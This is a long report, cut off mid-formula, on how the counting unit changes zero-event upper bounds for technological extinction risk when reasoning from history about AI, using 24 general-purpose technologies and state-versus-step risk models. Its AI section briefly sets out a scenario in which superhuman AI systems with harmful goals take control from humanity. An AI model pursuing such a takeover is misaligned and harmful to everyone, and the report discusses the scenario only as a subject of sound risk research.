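# Counting units and exposure time in base rates for technology catastrophes

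## What is a base rate for technology catastrophes, and why does it need a denominator?

Researchers and commentators who estimate the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe often start from the history of technology. Farming, printing, steam power, electricity and the computer each changed how people live, and humanity survived them all. AI is one more technology, the argument goes, so humanity will probably survive it too. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains the simplest version, which is that the base rate for human extinction is zero, so any estimate of the threat from technology should start from zero. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, the blogger Scott Alexander stated a version with a count in order to dispute it: people have made about a hundred major inventions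 since agriculture, none of them killed humanity, so the rate is about 0%.

Zero catastrophes gives an observed rate of zero whether the record covers three inventions, a hundred or a million, but a million harmless inventions would be far more reassuring than three. The denominator also needs a unit. A record of a hundred inventions since agriculture covers a hundred cases, or roughly eleven thousand years, or even more years if we add up the time each invention has been in use. Until someone specifies both the size of the denominator and its unit, the argument gives no number that anyone could apply to AI.

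Part of the dispute over such arguments is about which past cases resemble AI. Alexander answered the hundred inventions with a different set of cases, the dozen or so times a human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent one. Each time, he said, the successor wiped out its predecessor, which makes the base rate about 100%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that inductive estimates like these are unreliable for AI because no suitable set of cases exists. The choice of unit is a separate problem. Two people who agree that past technologies are the right comparison can still reach very different figures if one divides by the number of technologies and the other by years.

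### Base rates and exposure

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a set of past cases, per unit of something counted. The unit in the denominator is the counting unit. Exposure is the total opportunity for the event to have happened, measured in that unit.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, by Quigley, Revie and Dawson, gives the example of a hospital that is short of heart monitors and starts to place low-risk patients in ordinary beds. After six months and 100 such patients, none has had a cardiac arrest. The exposure is 100 if the counting unit is a patient and six if it is a month. Counting patients helps estimate the risk to the next patient, while counting months helps estimate the risk in the next month. The monthly estimate will mislead if the hospital is about to admit twice as many people.

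Exposure time must also include only years in which the danger in question was present. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed to limit the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. They add that this record does not similarly limit the risk from dangers our ancestors did not face, such as nuclear or biological warfare.

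### A rate per year and a total probability

Some base rates are measured per year and others per case, and the two are different kinds of quantity. This difficulty recurs throughout *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023), a collection of historical comparisons for the risk from superhuman AI. Asteroid risk is naturally expressed per year, while the risk from an invention may make more sense as a single figure for the whole event. The collection therefore gives separate estimates for ten years, for fifty years and per event.

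To get from a yearly figure to a total one needs the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate stays constant, the probability p that the event happens within a given time is

p = 1 − exp(−rate × time).

With a hazard rate of 1% a year and a horizon (the future period a risk estimate covers) of 30 years, rate times time is 0.3. The chance of getting through all 30 years without a catastrophe is exp(−0.3), or 74%, so the chance of at least one is 26%. Adding up the yearly rates would give 30%. The error grows with the horizon, and over a century addition would give 100%, whereas the formula gives 63%. For very small rates the two methods agree closely.

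The formula can also convert a total probability into a yearly rate. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) takes forecasts of extinction through a genetically engineered pandemic and, assuming a constant rate, derives a yearly risk of 0.00016% from the answers of superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting) and 0.02286% from those of subject experts. Over 30 years these rates come to about 0.005% and 0.7%. This calculation also involves a decision about when exposure begins, because it sets the risk at zero until such pathogens become possible to make.

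### What a record with no events can rule out

A count of zero is evidence against high rates, but it does not show that the rate is zero. The usual summary is the 95% upper bound, which is the highest rate at which there would still have been a 5% chance of recording no events. Its derivation is short and has one form for separate trials and another for continuous time.

Suppose there have been n separate trials, each with the same chance p of the event, and that the outcome of one does not affect another. The chance of escaping the event once is 1 − p, and the chance of escaping it n times is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

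p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the exposure is a time T with a constant hazard rate, the chance of no event is exp(−rate × T). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a rate of −ln(0.05)/T. Since ln(0.05) is about −2.996, the bound is very nearly 3/T.

For large n the formula for trials comes to almost the same thing, 3/n, and this is the rule of three, which Quigley and colleagues trace to a 1983 paper by the statisticians James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a single death, and limited it to series of more than 30. Below that number the shortcut drifts away from the exact answer and finally breaks down:

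| Trials without an event | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 300% |
| 2 | 78% | 150% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |

Anyone who counts a few dozen technologies or fewer should therefore use the exact form. The version for time has no such limit, because a rate, unlike a probability, can exceed one. It assumes a constant hazard, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if the hazard varied, the same calculation bounds its average over the period. They use this method with other cut-offs. With a cut-off at which the record has a 10% chance, they obtain a natural extinction rate below 1 in 87,000 a year; the 5% cut-off would give about 1 in 67,000.

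### A bound is not an estimate

The first row of the table shows why an upper bound should not be read as an estimate of the risk. After one technology has come and gone without disaster, the 95% upper bound on the risk is 95%. The bound is high because one case is almost no evidence, so it doesn't imply that the next technology will probably kill everyone. The true risk may lie anywhere below the bound, including very close to zero.

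Quigley and colleagues make the same point about the hospital. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% after 100 uneventful patients, but the likely risk is much nearer zero, and they propose 2/(5n) as an estimate, which here is 0.4%. The gap between bound and estimate is just as wide in Freitas-Groff's figures for technology. Freitas-Groff picked out historic inventions that might have seemed to threaten extinction, sorted them into about ten categories, and calculated the risk of extinction within ten years of a new category appearing. At a stricter 99% confidence level, the bound is 37% per category, while an estimate that combines the record with a neutral starting assumption is 4.5%. Counting the inventions singly (the figures imply about 90 of them) lowers the bound to 4.9% and the estimate to 0.5%, even though the historical record is the same.

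*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a paper on the statistics of events not yet seen, warns that using the bound as the estimate, for the sake of caution, may backfire once the number goes into a further calculation. It advises being "candid" about the whole range of uncertainty instead. One reason, according to Quigley and colleagues, is that when an analyst combines several bounds, their pessimism compounds and the result is more extreme than the 5% cut-off implies.

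The opposite mistake is to assume that any small bound means the risk is acceptable. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent examined published upper bounds on the chance that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider would destroy the Earth. One bound was about 1 in 50 million over ten years. With six billion people then alive, this allowed up to 120 expected deaths, and Kent found it far from reassuring. Whether a bound is low enough depends on how much harm the event would do, which cannot be calculated from a count of zero past events.

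### The event: human extinction

In all the worked examples, the event is human extinction caused by a technology, and the count is zero. Counting less severe disasters, such as one that kills a tenth of humanity, could change the numerator as well as the denominator.

Extinction is hard to count because nobody would be left to record it. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue that the Earth's long survival does not by itself show that destruction is rare, because observers can only live in places that have escaped it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this effect could distort their bound on natural extinction. If a single chance step makes a species capable of studying its own past, correcting for the effect loosens the bound by less than a factor of two. The distortion is severe only if that capability takes a long and nearly fixed time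 to develop, which they consider implausible.

Their result applies less well to technology. It assumes that the arrival of observers and the cause of extinction are independent, which is reasonable for asteroids but much less so for inventions, because the people who study the record are products of the same technical development. A bound calculated from survival without correcting for this dependence is, if anything, too tight. But the problem affects every counting unit, so it isn't a reason to prefer one over another.

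### Three ways to count two technologies

Suppose a world has only two technologies, one in use for the past 100 years and the other for the past 10, and neither has caused extinction. We can count the exposure in technologies, calendar years or technology-years. There are two technologies. There are 100 calendar years, because each year counts once however many technologies were in use, and the newer technology's 10 years fall within the older one's 100. A technology-year is one technology in use for one year, so there are 100 + 10 = 110 technology-years.

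| Counting unit | Exposure | 95% upper bound | What the bound applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 2 | 78% | One technology, over its whole time in use |
| Calendar year | 100 | 3.0% a year | One year, with all technologies in use together |
| Technology-year | 110 | 2.7% a year | One technology in use for one year |

The 78% is a total probability and the other two figures are yearly rates, so comparing them requires a common time horizon. Over 30 years, the yearly rates give probabilities of 59% and 56%. All three results are high because two technologies and a century are very little evidence.

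The units look interchangeable here only because the example is small. Adding a third technology that is also 100 years old raises the number of technologies to three and the technology-years to 210, but leaves the calendar years at 100. If ten years pass without a catastrophe in the original world instead, the calendar years rise to 110 and the technology-years to 130, but the number of technologies stays at two. On a realistic list, which covers thousands of years and dozens of technologies, these differences accumulate and the bounds are far apart.

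### The list of 24

The realistic list used for this purpose comes from economic history. In their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*, the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar named 24 general-purpose technologies, that is, technologies with many uses that change much of an economy. In rough order of appearance they are:

- **Before the Middle Ages:** the domestication of plants, the domestication of animals, the smelting of ore, the wheel, writing, bronze and iron.
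- **From the Middle Ages to the 19th century:** the water wheel, the three-masted sailing ship, printing, the factory system, the steam engine, railways, the iron steamship, the internal combustion engine and electricity.
- **The 20th and 21st centuries:** the automobile, the airplane, mass production, the computer, lean production, the internet, biotechnology and nanotechnology.

The book defines a general-purpose technology by four criteria. It is a single, recognisable generic technology; it starts with much room for improvement and comes into wide use across the economy; it has many different uses; and it has many spillover effects on other activities. A later review by Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, expanded these into six characteristics, including having no close substitute and enabling further inventions that would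 otherwise be impossible or unprofitable.

These criteria leave borderline cases open to argument. In a review of the book, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006) asked why ships qualify and the screw does not, when almost every mechanical construction needs screws, and doubted whether "factory production" is a technique at all. Bekar and colleagues accept that these technologies differ from others in degree. They also judge that the laser has all six characteristics, yet it is not among the 24.

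The list's one clear merit for work on extinction risk is that its authors compiled it to explain economic growth, so nobody can have chosen the entries to make AI look safe or dangerous. Because the list was meant to explain growth, however, none of its criteria concerns the capacity to do harm. It includes lean production but not gunpowder or nuclear weapons.

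## How far apart are the answers when one record is counted three ways?

The list of 24 technologies, counted up to 2026, gives a 95% upper bound on extinction risk of 11.7% if the unit is a technology. Over a 30-year horizon, the bound is 0.85% if the unit is a calendar year and 0.17% if it is a technology-year. The highest figure is about 70 times the lowest, although all three use the same technologies and the same count of zero extinctions.

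*A toy model for technological existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found a similar spread by another method. It treats technological progress as drawing balls from an urn in which a black ball means extinction. It applies Laplace's law of succession, a formula that estimates the chance of a first event from the number of trials without one. With one draw a year since farming began, or about 10,000 draws, the chance of extinction in the next century is 1%. Starting the count 250 years ago raises this to 28%. One draw for each year lived by each person since 1750 gives 62%, and one draw for each billion dollars of economic output gives 90%.

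Those four figures are estimates, not upper bounds. The change from 1% to 28% comes from shortening the record, while the later changes come from changing the unit. Keeping the list, the event and the end date fixed isolates the effect of the unit.

### Years in use for each technology

The start years below follow the dates in Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's book. *Long-Term Growth Driven by a Sequence of General Purpose Technologies* (Schaefer, Schiess and Wehrli, 2014) reprints those dates as a table. For most of the oldest entries, the book gives a range, such as 9000 to 8000 BC for the domestication of plants, and the start year is the midpoint. Many later entries are dated only to a century or part of one, so their start years are judgements. For example, mass production starts in 1913 with Ford's moving assembly line, and biotechnology in 1973 with early experiments in recombinant DNA.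 Nanotechnology starts in 2000, about the earliest year that fits the book's date of "sometime in the 21st century".

The exposures and the bounds derived from them are this report's own calculations and do not appear in the book. There was no year zero, so 8500 BC is 10,525 years before 2026.

| Technology | Start year | Years in use to 2026 | Share of all technology-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestication of plants | 8500 BC | 10,525 | 19.8% |
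| Domestication of animals | 8000 BC | 10,025 | 18.9% |
| Smelting of ore | 7500 BC | 9,525 | 18.0% |
| Wheel | 3500 BC | 5,525 | 10.4% |
| Writing | 3300 BC | 5,325 | 10.0% |
| Bronze | 2800 BC | 4,825 | 9.1% |
| Iron | 1200 BC | 3,225 | 6.1% |
| Water wheel | AD 750 | 1,276 | 2.4% |
| Three-masted sailing ship | 1450 | 576 | 1.1% |
| Printing | 1550 | 476 | 0.90% |
| Steam engine | 1785 | 241 | 0.45% |
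| Factory system | 1785 | 241 | 0.45% |
| Railways | 1850 | 176 | 0.33% |
| Iron steamship | 1850 | 176 | 0.33% |
| Internal combustion engine | 1885 | 141 | 0.27% |
| Electricity | 1885 | 141 | 0.27% |
| Automobile | 1905 | 121 | 0.23% |
| Airplane | 1905 | 121 | 0.23% |
| Mass production | 1913 | 113 | 0.21% |
| Computer | 1945 | 81 | 0.15% |
| Lean production | 1955 | 71 | 0.13% |
| Biotechnology | 1973 | 53 | 0.10% |
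| Internet | 1995 | 31 | 0.06% |
| Nanotechnology | 2000 | 26 | 0.05% |
| **Total** | | **53,036** | **100%** |

The record contains 24 technologies, 10,525 calendar years and 53,036 technology-years. The calendar years run from the domestication of plants, the oldest entry.

The table simplifies by counting every technology up to 2026. Bekar and colleagues point out that the three-masted ship has almost disappeared and that the classic steam engine survives only in specialised niches. They add that any end date must be somewhat arbitrary. One study of electricity ended its period in 1930, though many later inventions depended on electric power. These choices have very little effect on the total. Ending the sailing ship in 1900 and the steam engine in 1950 would remove 202 technology-years, or 0.4%. Even ending bronze at the arrival of iron, which is far too early, would remove only 6%.

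The book's own date ranges have a similarly small effect. Using the earliest or latest date in each range moves the total by 4% either way. People could disagree more over what counts as a technology's beginning, but that would be a different kind of argument from the one about units.

### The three bounds

For technologies, the bound comes from the formula for separate trials. With n = 24 it is

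1 − 0.05^(1/24) = 11.7%.

The rule of three would give 12.5%, but it is too rough for a list this short. For the two units of time, the yearly bound is again 2.996 divided by the exposure.

| Counting unit | Exposure | 95% upper bound | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 24 | 11.7% per technology | 11.7%, if all the risk falls within 30 years |
| Calendar year | 10,525 | 0.028% a year | 0.85% |
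| Technology-year | 53,036 | 0.0056% a year | 0.17% |

The per-technology figure covers a technology's whole time in use, so entering it in the 30-year column means assuming that the danger comes early. On that assumption, it is 14 times the calendar-year figure and 69 times the technology-year figure.

We can see where these ratios come from by asking how many harmless technologies it would take to produce the lower bounds. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, used the exact formula in reverse like this to plan small medical trials. The cancer drug cisplatin causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. Carter and Woolson calculated that seven patients would have to receive an added protective treatment, and all keep their hearing, to show with 90% confidence that the rate was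 now below 31%.

Applied to technologies, the same calculation would require 1,768 of them without a catastrophe to give a bound of 0.17%. The record's 53,036 technology-years contain the same number of 30-year periods, so counting technology-years treats the record as 1,768 successful trials, each consisting of one technology in use for 30 years. Counting calendar years treats it as 351 trials, each consisting of 30 years of history, and counting technologies treats it as 24, one for each technology.

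The 95% level is a convention too, and Carter and Woolson recommend the exact formula partly because it works at any level. At 99%, the three bounds rise to 17.5%, 1.3% and 0.26%. At 50%, they fall to 2.8%, 0.20% and 0.04%, the rates at which the record would have had an even chance of containing no extinctions. Moving from 50% to 99% raises each bound by a factor of six or seven, but the highest bound is around 70 times the lowest at every level, so stating the unit matters more than settling the confidence level.

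Adding a technology to the list lowers the per-technology bound by the same amount whatever its age, but an older technology adds more technology-years. Mokyr questioned the omission of both the laser and the lever. Adding the laser, with a start year of 1960, would lower the per-technology bound from 11.7% to 11.3% and increase the technology-years by only 0.1%. Adding the lever instead, with the same start year as farming, would also lower the bound to 11.3% but would increase the technology-years by 20%, and that start year is certainly too late. Neither addition would change the number of calendar years.

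### Most of the exposure is ancient

The seven oldest technologies, from the domestication of plants to iron, account for 48,975 of the 53,036 technology-years, or 92%. Plant domestication, animal domestication and smelting account for 57% of the total. The fourteen technologies that have arrived since the steam engine account for 1,733 technology-years, or about 3%, although they make up more than half of the list.

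This happens because the technologies arrived at an increasing pace. Schaefer and colleagues treat the shortening interval between general-purpose technologies as one of two basic facts that a theory of long-term growth should explain, and they attribute it at least partly to the growing stock of knowledge that new inventions can draw on. On the dates used here, the first seven technologies arrived about 1,200 years apart on average, and the last fourteen about 17 years apart. Whenever arrivals speed up like this, most of the technologies will be young, and a few old ones will account for most of the accumulated time.

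The technology-year bound therefore comes almost entirely from farming, metals, the wheel and writing. Leaving out the fourteen modern technologies, which cover two and a half centuries of engines, electricity and computers, would only raise it from 0.0056% to 0.0058% a year.

The bound limits the danger from modern technology only if a computer has the same hazard rate as a wheel. If the rates differ, it limits their average, weighted by each technology's years in use, and the seven oldest technologies have 92% of the weight. If the ten technologies before the steam engine carried no risk, the upper bound on the average hazard rate of the fourteen later ones would be 0.17% a year each, which is 31 times the bound for the full list.

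The next table repeats the calculation on shorter lists. Each row covers only the technologies named and the time since the first of them appeared.

| Technologies included | Number | Calendar years | Technology-years | 30-year bound, by technology | 30-year bound, by calendar year | 30-year bound, by technology-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 24 | 10,525 | 53,036 | 11.7% | 0.85% | 0.17% |
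| Water wheel and later | 17 | 1,276 | 4,061 | 16.2% | 6.8% | 2.2% |
| Steam engine and later | 14 | 241 | 1,733 | 19.3% | 31% | 5.1% |
| Automobile and later | 8 | 121 | 617 | 31% | 52% | 13.6% |

Leaving out the seven ancient technologies multiplies the technology-year figure by 13, and leaving out everything before steam multiplies it by 30, to about 5%. The per-technology figure less than doubles. All the bounds rise only because there is less evidence. Someone who thinks the wheel is irrelevant to AI should still use one of the lower rows of the table, though the guarantee will be much weaker.

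The unit that gives the highest bound also changes with the list, so no unit is the cautious choice in all cases. On the full list, counting by technology gives the highest bound, but on the list from the steam engine onwards, counting by calendar year does. The two give the same answer when the horizon equals the number of calendar years divided by the number of technologies. For the full list that is 439 years, so with a 30-year horizon the calendar-year bound is smaller than the per-technology bound. For the list since steam it is 17 years, so with the same 30-year horizon the calendar-year bound is larger.

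### Agriculture and the internet

The extreme case is a record with only one technology. The domestication of plants has 10,525 years of exposure and a bound of 0.028% a year. The internet has 31 years of exposure and a bound of 9.7% a year, about 340 times as high. Over 30 years, the bounds are 0.85% and 94%.

If the unit is a technology, the difference disappears. Agriculture and the internet each count as one technology without a catastrophe, so each gives an upper bound of 95%, even though agriculture is ten thousand years old and the internet three decades old.

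Neither comparison measures how dangerous the two technologies are. The factor of 340 is 10,525 divided by 31. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found a similar effect for natural extinction when they changed only the length of the record. Their bound fell from 1 in 87,000 a year to 1 in 870,000 when they used the two million years of the genus *Homo* instead of the 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*, although the natural hazards, such as asteroids, were the same in both calculations. Record length also explains the gap between their results and those for technology. The calendar-year bound for the list of 24 is about 1 in 3,500 a year, while 200,000 years with the same 5% cut-off give about 1 in 67,000. The first bound is 19 times as high because its record is one-nineteenth as long, so the comparison provides no evidence that technology is riskier than nature.

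A young technology's bound will also fall as years pass without an extinction, even if no one learns more about how the technology works. If the internet is still in use in 2056 and has caused no extinction, its yearly bound will be 4.9%, about half what it is now. If that record continued, the bound would reach agriculture's present figure in the year 12520.

### Why calendar years give five times the figure for technology-years

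The calendar-year bound is 0.028% both for the domestication of plants alone and for the whole list of 24 technologies, because the other 23 add no calendar years. For the whole list, though, the bound applies to the combined danger from all 24 technologies rather than the danger from one.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues chose survival time because adding up separate estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes and other known hazards could miss one that nobody has thought of. The length of time humanity has survived puts an upper bound on the total risk from all natural sources, known or unknown. The calendar-year bound does the same for technology, including technologies missing from the list, such as gunpowder, because humanity survived those in the same years.

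The technology-year bound is for one technology at a time, and a short calculation connects the two. Suppose every technology has the same constant hazard rate r. In a year when K technologies are in use, the combined hazard rate is r × K. Over the whole record, the combined hazard adds up to r times the number of technology-years, so the chance of no extinction is

exp(−r × 53,036).

The number of technology-years is the number of calendar years multiplied by the average number of technologies in use:

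53,036 = 10,525 × 5.04.

The bound on the combined yearly rate is therefore 5.04 times the bound on r, or 0.0056% × 5.04 = 0.028%. The two counts agree about the past, since one gives the total and the other gives each technology's share of it.

The calendar-year and technology-year bounds diverge when applied to the future, because the historical average of five technologies in use describes the present poorly. People had at most three of the listed technologies for almost half of the 10,525 years, and no more than seven for 88% of them. All 24 have been in use together only since 2000. If each carries its own risk, today's combined risk comes from 24 technologies rather than five. Multiplying the technology-year bound by 24 gives 0.14% a year, or 4.0% over 30 years, while the calendar-year bound gives 0.85% over the same period.

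Snyder-Beattie and colleagues limit their bound to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over the period. That condition may not hold here, which is a minor concern for asteroids but a serious one for technology, because the number of technologies in use has grown from one to 24 during the record. Using the calendar-year figure for the next 30 years means assuming that this growth did not increase the danger.

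### Where technologies and technology-years agree

The largest gap, between 11.7% and 0.17%, depends on the time horizon, because the per-technology bound stays constant while the other two rise as the horizon lengthens.

| Horizon | By technology | By calendar year | By technology-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 11.7% | 0.85% | 0.17% |
| 100 years | 11.7% | 2.8% | 0.56% |
| 439 years | 11.7% | 11.7% | 2.4% |
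| 1,000 years | 11.7% | 25% | 5.5% |
| 2,210 years | 11.7% | 47% | 11.7% |
| 5,000 years | 11.7% | 76% | 25% |

The per-technology and technology-year columns meet at 2,210 years, which is the mean exposure of the 24 technologies (53,036 divided by 24). They meet there exactly, whatever the list. The technology-year bound on the rate is −ln(0.05) divided by the total exposure. Multiplying it by the mean exposure cancels the total and leaves −ln(0.05)/24. The probability is then

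1 − exp(ln(0.05)/24) = 1 − 0.05^(1/24),

which is the per-technology formula.

So the two counts give the same probability for a technology that stays in use for about 2,200 years. At 30 years they differ by a factor of 69, because counting technology-years spreads the 11.7% over the whole period and keeps only the part that falls within those 30 years. The factor is slightly below 2,210 divided by 30, which is 74, because the probability in the formula does not rise in exact proportion to time.

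The median technology on the list has been in use for about 210 years, so the mean of 2,210 years is not typical. Seven technologies have been in use for longer than the mean and seventeen for less. The nearest to it are iron, at 3,225 years, and the water wheel, at 1,276. For most of the list, a per-technology figure reflects a century or two of experience, and for the internet three decades.

On a list of recent technologies, the mean exposure is much closer to the forecast horizon, so the choice between these two units matters less. If the list starts with the steam engine, the mean is 124 years and the 30-year bounds are 19.3% and 5.1%, which differ by a factor of about four. If it starts with the automobile, the mean is 77 years and the bounds differ by a factor of 2.3. The gap on the full list is very large only because the record includes some very old technologies and the forecast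 horizon is short.

### Risk from one technology and risk from all of them

A base rate for technological catastrophe may refer to the danger from one technology, such as AI, or from technology in general. The three units rank differently on these two questions. To answer the second question by counting technologies, we need to estimate how many new ones will arrive. Schaefer and colleagues cite a count of seven in the 20th century, or about two in 30 years. The chance that at least one of two new technologies causes extinction then has an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(2/24), or 22%.

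| Counting unit | One technology, 30 years | All technology, next 30 years | Assumption for the last column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 11.7% | 22% | Two new technologies arrive, and older ones pose no further risk |
| Calendar year | 0.85% at most | 0.85% | Combined risk stays at its historical average |
| Technology-year | 0.17% | 4.0% | All 24 stay in use, each with the same hazard rate |

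Counting technology-years gives the lowest figure for a single technology, while counting calendar years gives the lowest figure for all technology together, by a factor of nearly five. The calendar-year figure is the same in both columns because it is not divided among the technologies. A forecaster who quotes 0.85% as the limit for AI is in effect giving AI alone the limit for all technologies combined.

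The last column also shows how *A toy model for technological existential risk* reached 62% and 90%. Past exposure sets the estimated rate, and future exposure sets how much risk that rate produces. The post counts about 620 billion person-years since 1750 and expects about a trillion in the next century, so the next century contains more trials than the whole record. The difference is larger for output, with nearly ten times as much expected in the next century as since 1750. Counting by calendar year cannot have this effect, because the next century contains 100 years however many people are alive or technologies are in use.

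## What does each unit assume about how the danger arises?

Each counting unit assumes a different pattern for the hazard rate over a technology's life. Printing, for example, has been used for 476 years without killing everyone. Counting technology-years treats each of those years as equally dangerous, so every further safe year is new evidence. Counting technologies treats printing as a single trial, with the same result after one year as after a thousand. Counting calendar years ignores printing itself and measures only how long the society that used it has survived.

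Nobody can test these assumptions against past cases, because no technology has caused human extinction. The choice of unit therefore has to be based on an account of how a technology might cause extinction, and especially when in the technology's life the danger would come.

### The hazard pattern behind each unit

In *Survivorship curves and existential risk* (2017), Anders Sandberg borrowed the survival curve from the study of mortality. It plots the chance that something is still alive against time. If humanity faces a constant hazard rate, its survival curve is an exponential decay, so the chance of survival shrinks by the same percentage every century. On a logarithmic scale the curve becomes a straight downward line, and the hazard rate sets its slope. A danger that comes all at once appears instead as a vertical drop at one date and adds nothing to the slope afterwards.

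Counting technology-years assumes that each technology adds a constant risk per year for as long as people use it, so a year of using the wheel in 2026 is as dangerous as a year of using it in 3500 BC. Counting technologies assumes that each one poses a one-time risk and is harmless from then on. Counting calendar years assumes that the total risk per year has been constant since 8500 BC and did not change when steam engines, airplanes or computers arrived.

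| Counting unit | Assumed hazard | The assumption fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-year | Constant for each technology, at every age | New technologies are more dangerous than established ones, or less |
| Technology | One lump per technology, however long its use | Danger continues for as long as the technology is in use |
| Calendar year | Constant for society as a whole, whatever it has invented | New inventions raise or lower the total danger |

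Sandberg's expectation for humanity is closest to the first row. If each dangerous invention adds some lasting risk, the total hazard rises as inventions accumulate and the survival curve bends downwards, perhaps with a few sudden drops still to come.

### State risk and step risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the two basic patterns state risk and step risk in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a state risk as one that comes from being in some condition and grows with the time spent there. For example, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, unless someone deflects it. The entry defines a step risk as one that comes from moving into a new condition, and its total does not generally depend on how long the move takes. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this a transition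 risk in *The Precipice* (2020).

One technology can pose both step and state risks. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That was a step risk, and it ended with the early tests. The risk of nuclear war is a state risk, because it lasts as long as the arsenals do.

Counting technology-years fits a state risk that belongs to each technology, while counting technologies fits a step risk. Counting calendar years also fits a state risk, but the state is being a human society with any tools at all.

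Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, put the distinction into a formula that shows how special the step-risk assumption is. In a simplified version, with safety policy held fixed, suppose that technology advances at speed v and that the hazard rate is proportional to v^ζ. Covering a given distance D of technological progress takes D/v years. The total risk accumulated on the way is therefore proportional to

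v^ζ × D/v = D × v^(ζ−1).

If ζ is 0, the hazard does not depend on speed, as with a state risk, and going twice as fast halves the total risk because people spend half as long in each dangerous condition. If ζ is 1, each advance carries the same risk whether it takes a year or a century, which is what counting technologies assumes. If ζ is 2, going twice as fast doubles the total risk, for instance because people have less time to learn from one advance before the next. So a technology that poses a step risk may be more dangerous when introduced quickly than when introduced slowly, and counting it as one in both cases misses that difference.

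The full model also lets the risk of each advance depend on the level of technology already reached. If later steps are more dangerous than earlier ones, 24 safe steps are weaker evidence about the next one than the 11.7% bound implies.

For state risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard rate depend on the overall level of technology. This challenges the calendar-year count, because years spent at an earlier level are evidence about that level only. Ord places one change of level in the 20th century. He told Andy Fitch in an interview that the atomic bomb first raised the risks people pose to themselves above the natural background, and that there have been too few generations of technological progress "to know what the once-a-century events look like". If only the years since 1945 count, the calendar-year exposure falls from 10,525 years to 81, and the upper bound over the next 30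 years rises from 0.85% to 67%.

### Is AI a state risk or a step risk?

*State vs. step risk* names AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. The argument depends on a particular story about how AI could cause extinction, in which people build systems much more capable than themselves. If those systems have harmful goals, humanity may lose control soon afterwards. If they do not, they can help prevent later disasters, including ones caused by other AI, and most of the danger is over. On this account, the important number is the chance that the transition fails, which has no time unit.

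Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) builds a model on this account and compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery. The patient faces a small risk every day without the operation and a much larger one during it. In the model, people face a constant yearly risk of death before the launch, a one-time risk that the launch kills everyone, and a much lower yearly risk of death if it succeeds. The one-time risk falls as safety research advances during the wait, so it is not fixed even for one technology.

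There is a separate dispute about how large the step risk is compared with the risks of waiting. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, Bostrom considers the state risks before advanced AI low relative to the step risk from AI.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI is a step risk. Bostrom concedes that there may be no single launch, only a gradual series of advances and deployments, though he expects his main conclusions to carry over. More basically, a step risk ends only if the condition that follows the step is safe. Bostrom's model assumes that it is. If people can go on misusing powerful AI, or if each year of relying on it brings another chance of a fatal failure, the danger continues for as long as AI is in use, which makes AI more like a nuclear arsenal than like surgery.

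A single model can also fit both classifications. In 2024 the economist Charles Jones published a model in which society decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. Bostrom describes the extinction risk as constant for each year the AI runs, which sounds like a state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat it as a transition risk, in which each proportional advance in technology carries the same danger. Both descriptions can hold because, at a steady rate of growth, technology advances by the same proportion every year, so years and steps are interchangeable as units. The distinction matters only when the pace of progress changes. The pace of AI progress has changed a great deal, so a forecaster has to decide whether a year with twice as much progress counts as one unit of exposure or two.

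The step-risk account is more convincing for a sudden loss of control, and the state-risk account for misuse and accidents. A forecast that covers both needs both kinds of exposure. Either classification has to fit the past technologies as well as AI. Dividing by 24 is informative about AI's step risk only if the arrival of technologies such as the wheel and lean production also carried a real possibility of extinction. If most of the technologies on the list never carried that risk, they can't be counted as 24 successful trials.

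### One formula for the different units

Between a single lump and a constant hazard there are many intermediate cases, in which a technology is most dangerous when new and becomes safer without ever becoming entirely safe. One formula covers them all. Suppose that the hazard each technology has accumulated by a given age is

c × age^k,

where c is a constant shared by all technologies and k sets the shape. With k = 1, accumulated hazard grows in proportion to age, so the hazard rate is constant. With k = 0, age^k is 1 at every age, so the whole hazard arrives at the start. Between 0 and 1, hazard keeps accumulating but ever more slowly. Statisticians call the resulting distribution of survival times a Weibull distribution, and Sandberg uses it for hazards that rise or fall as a power of time.

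The bound follows by the same steps as before. The chance that none of the technologies has caused extinction is

exp(−c × sum of age^k).

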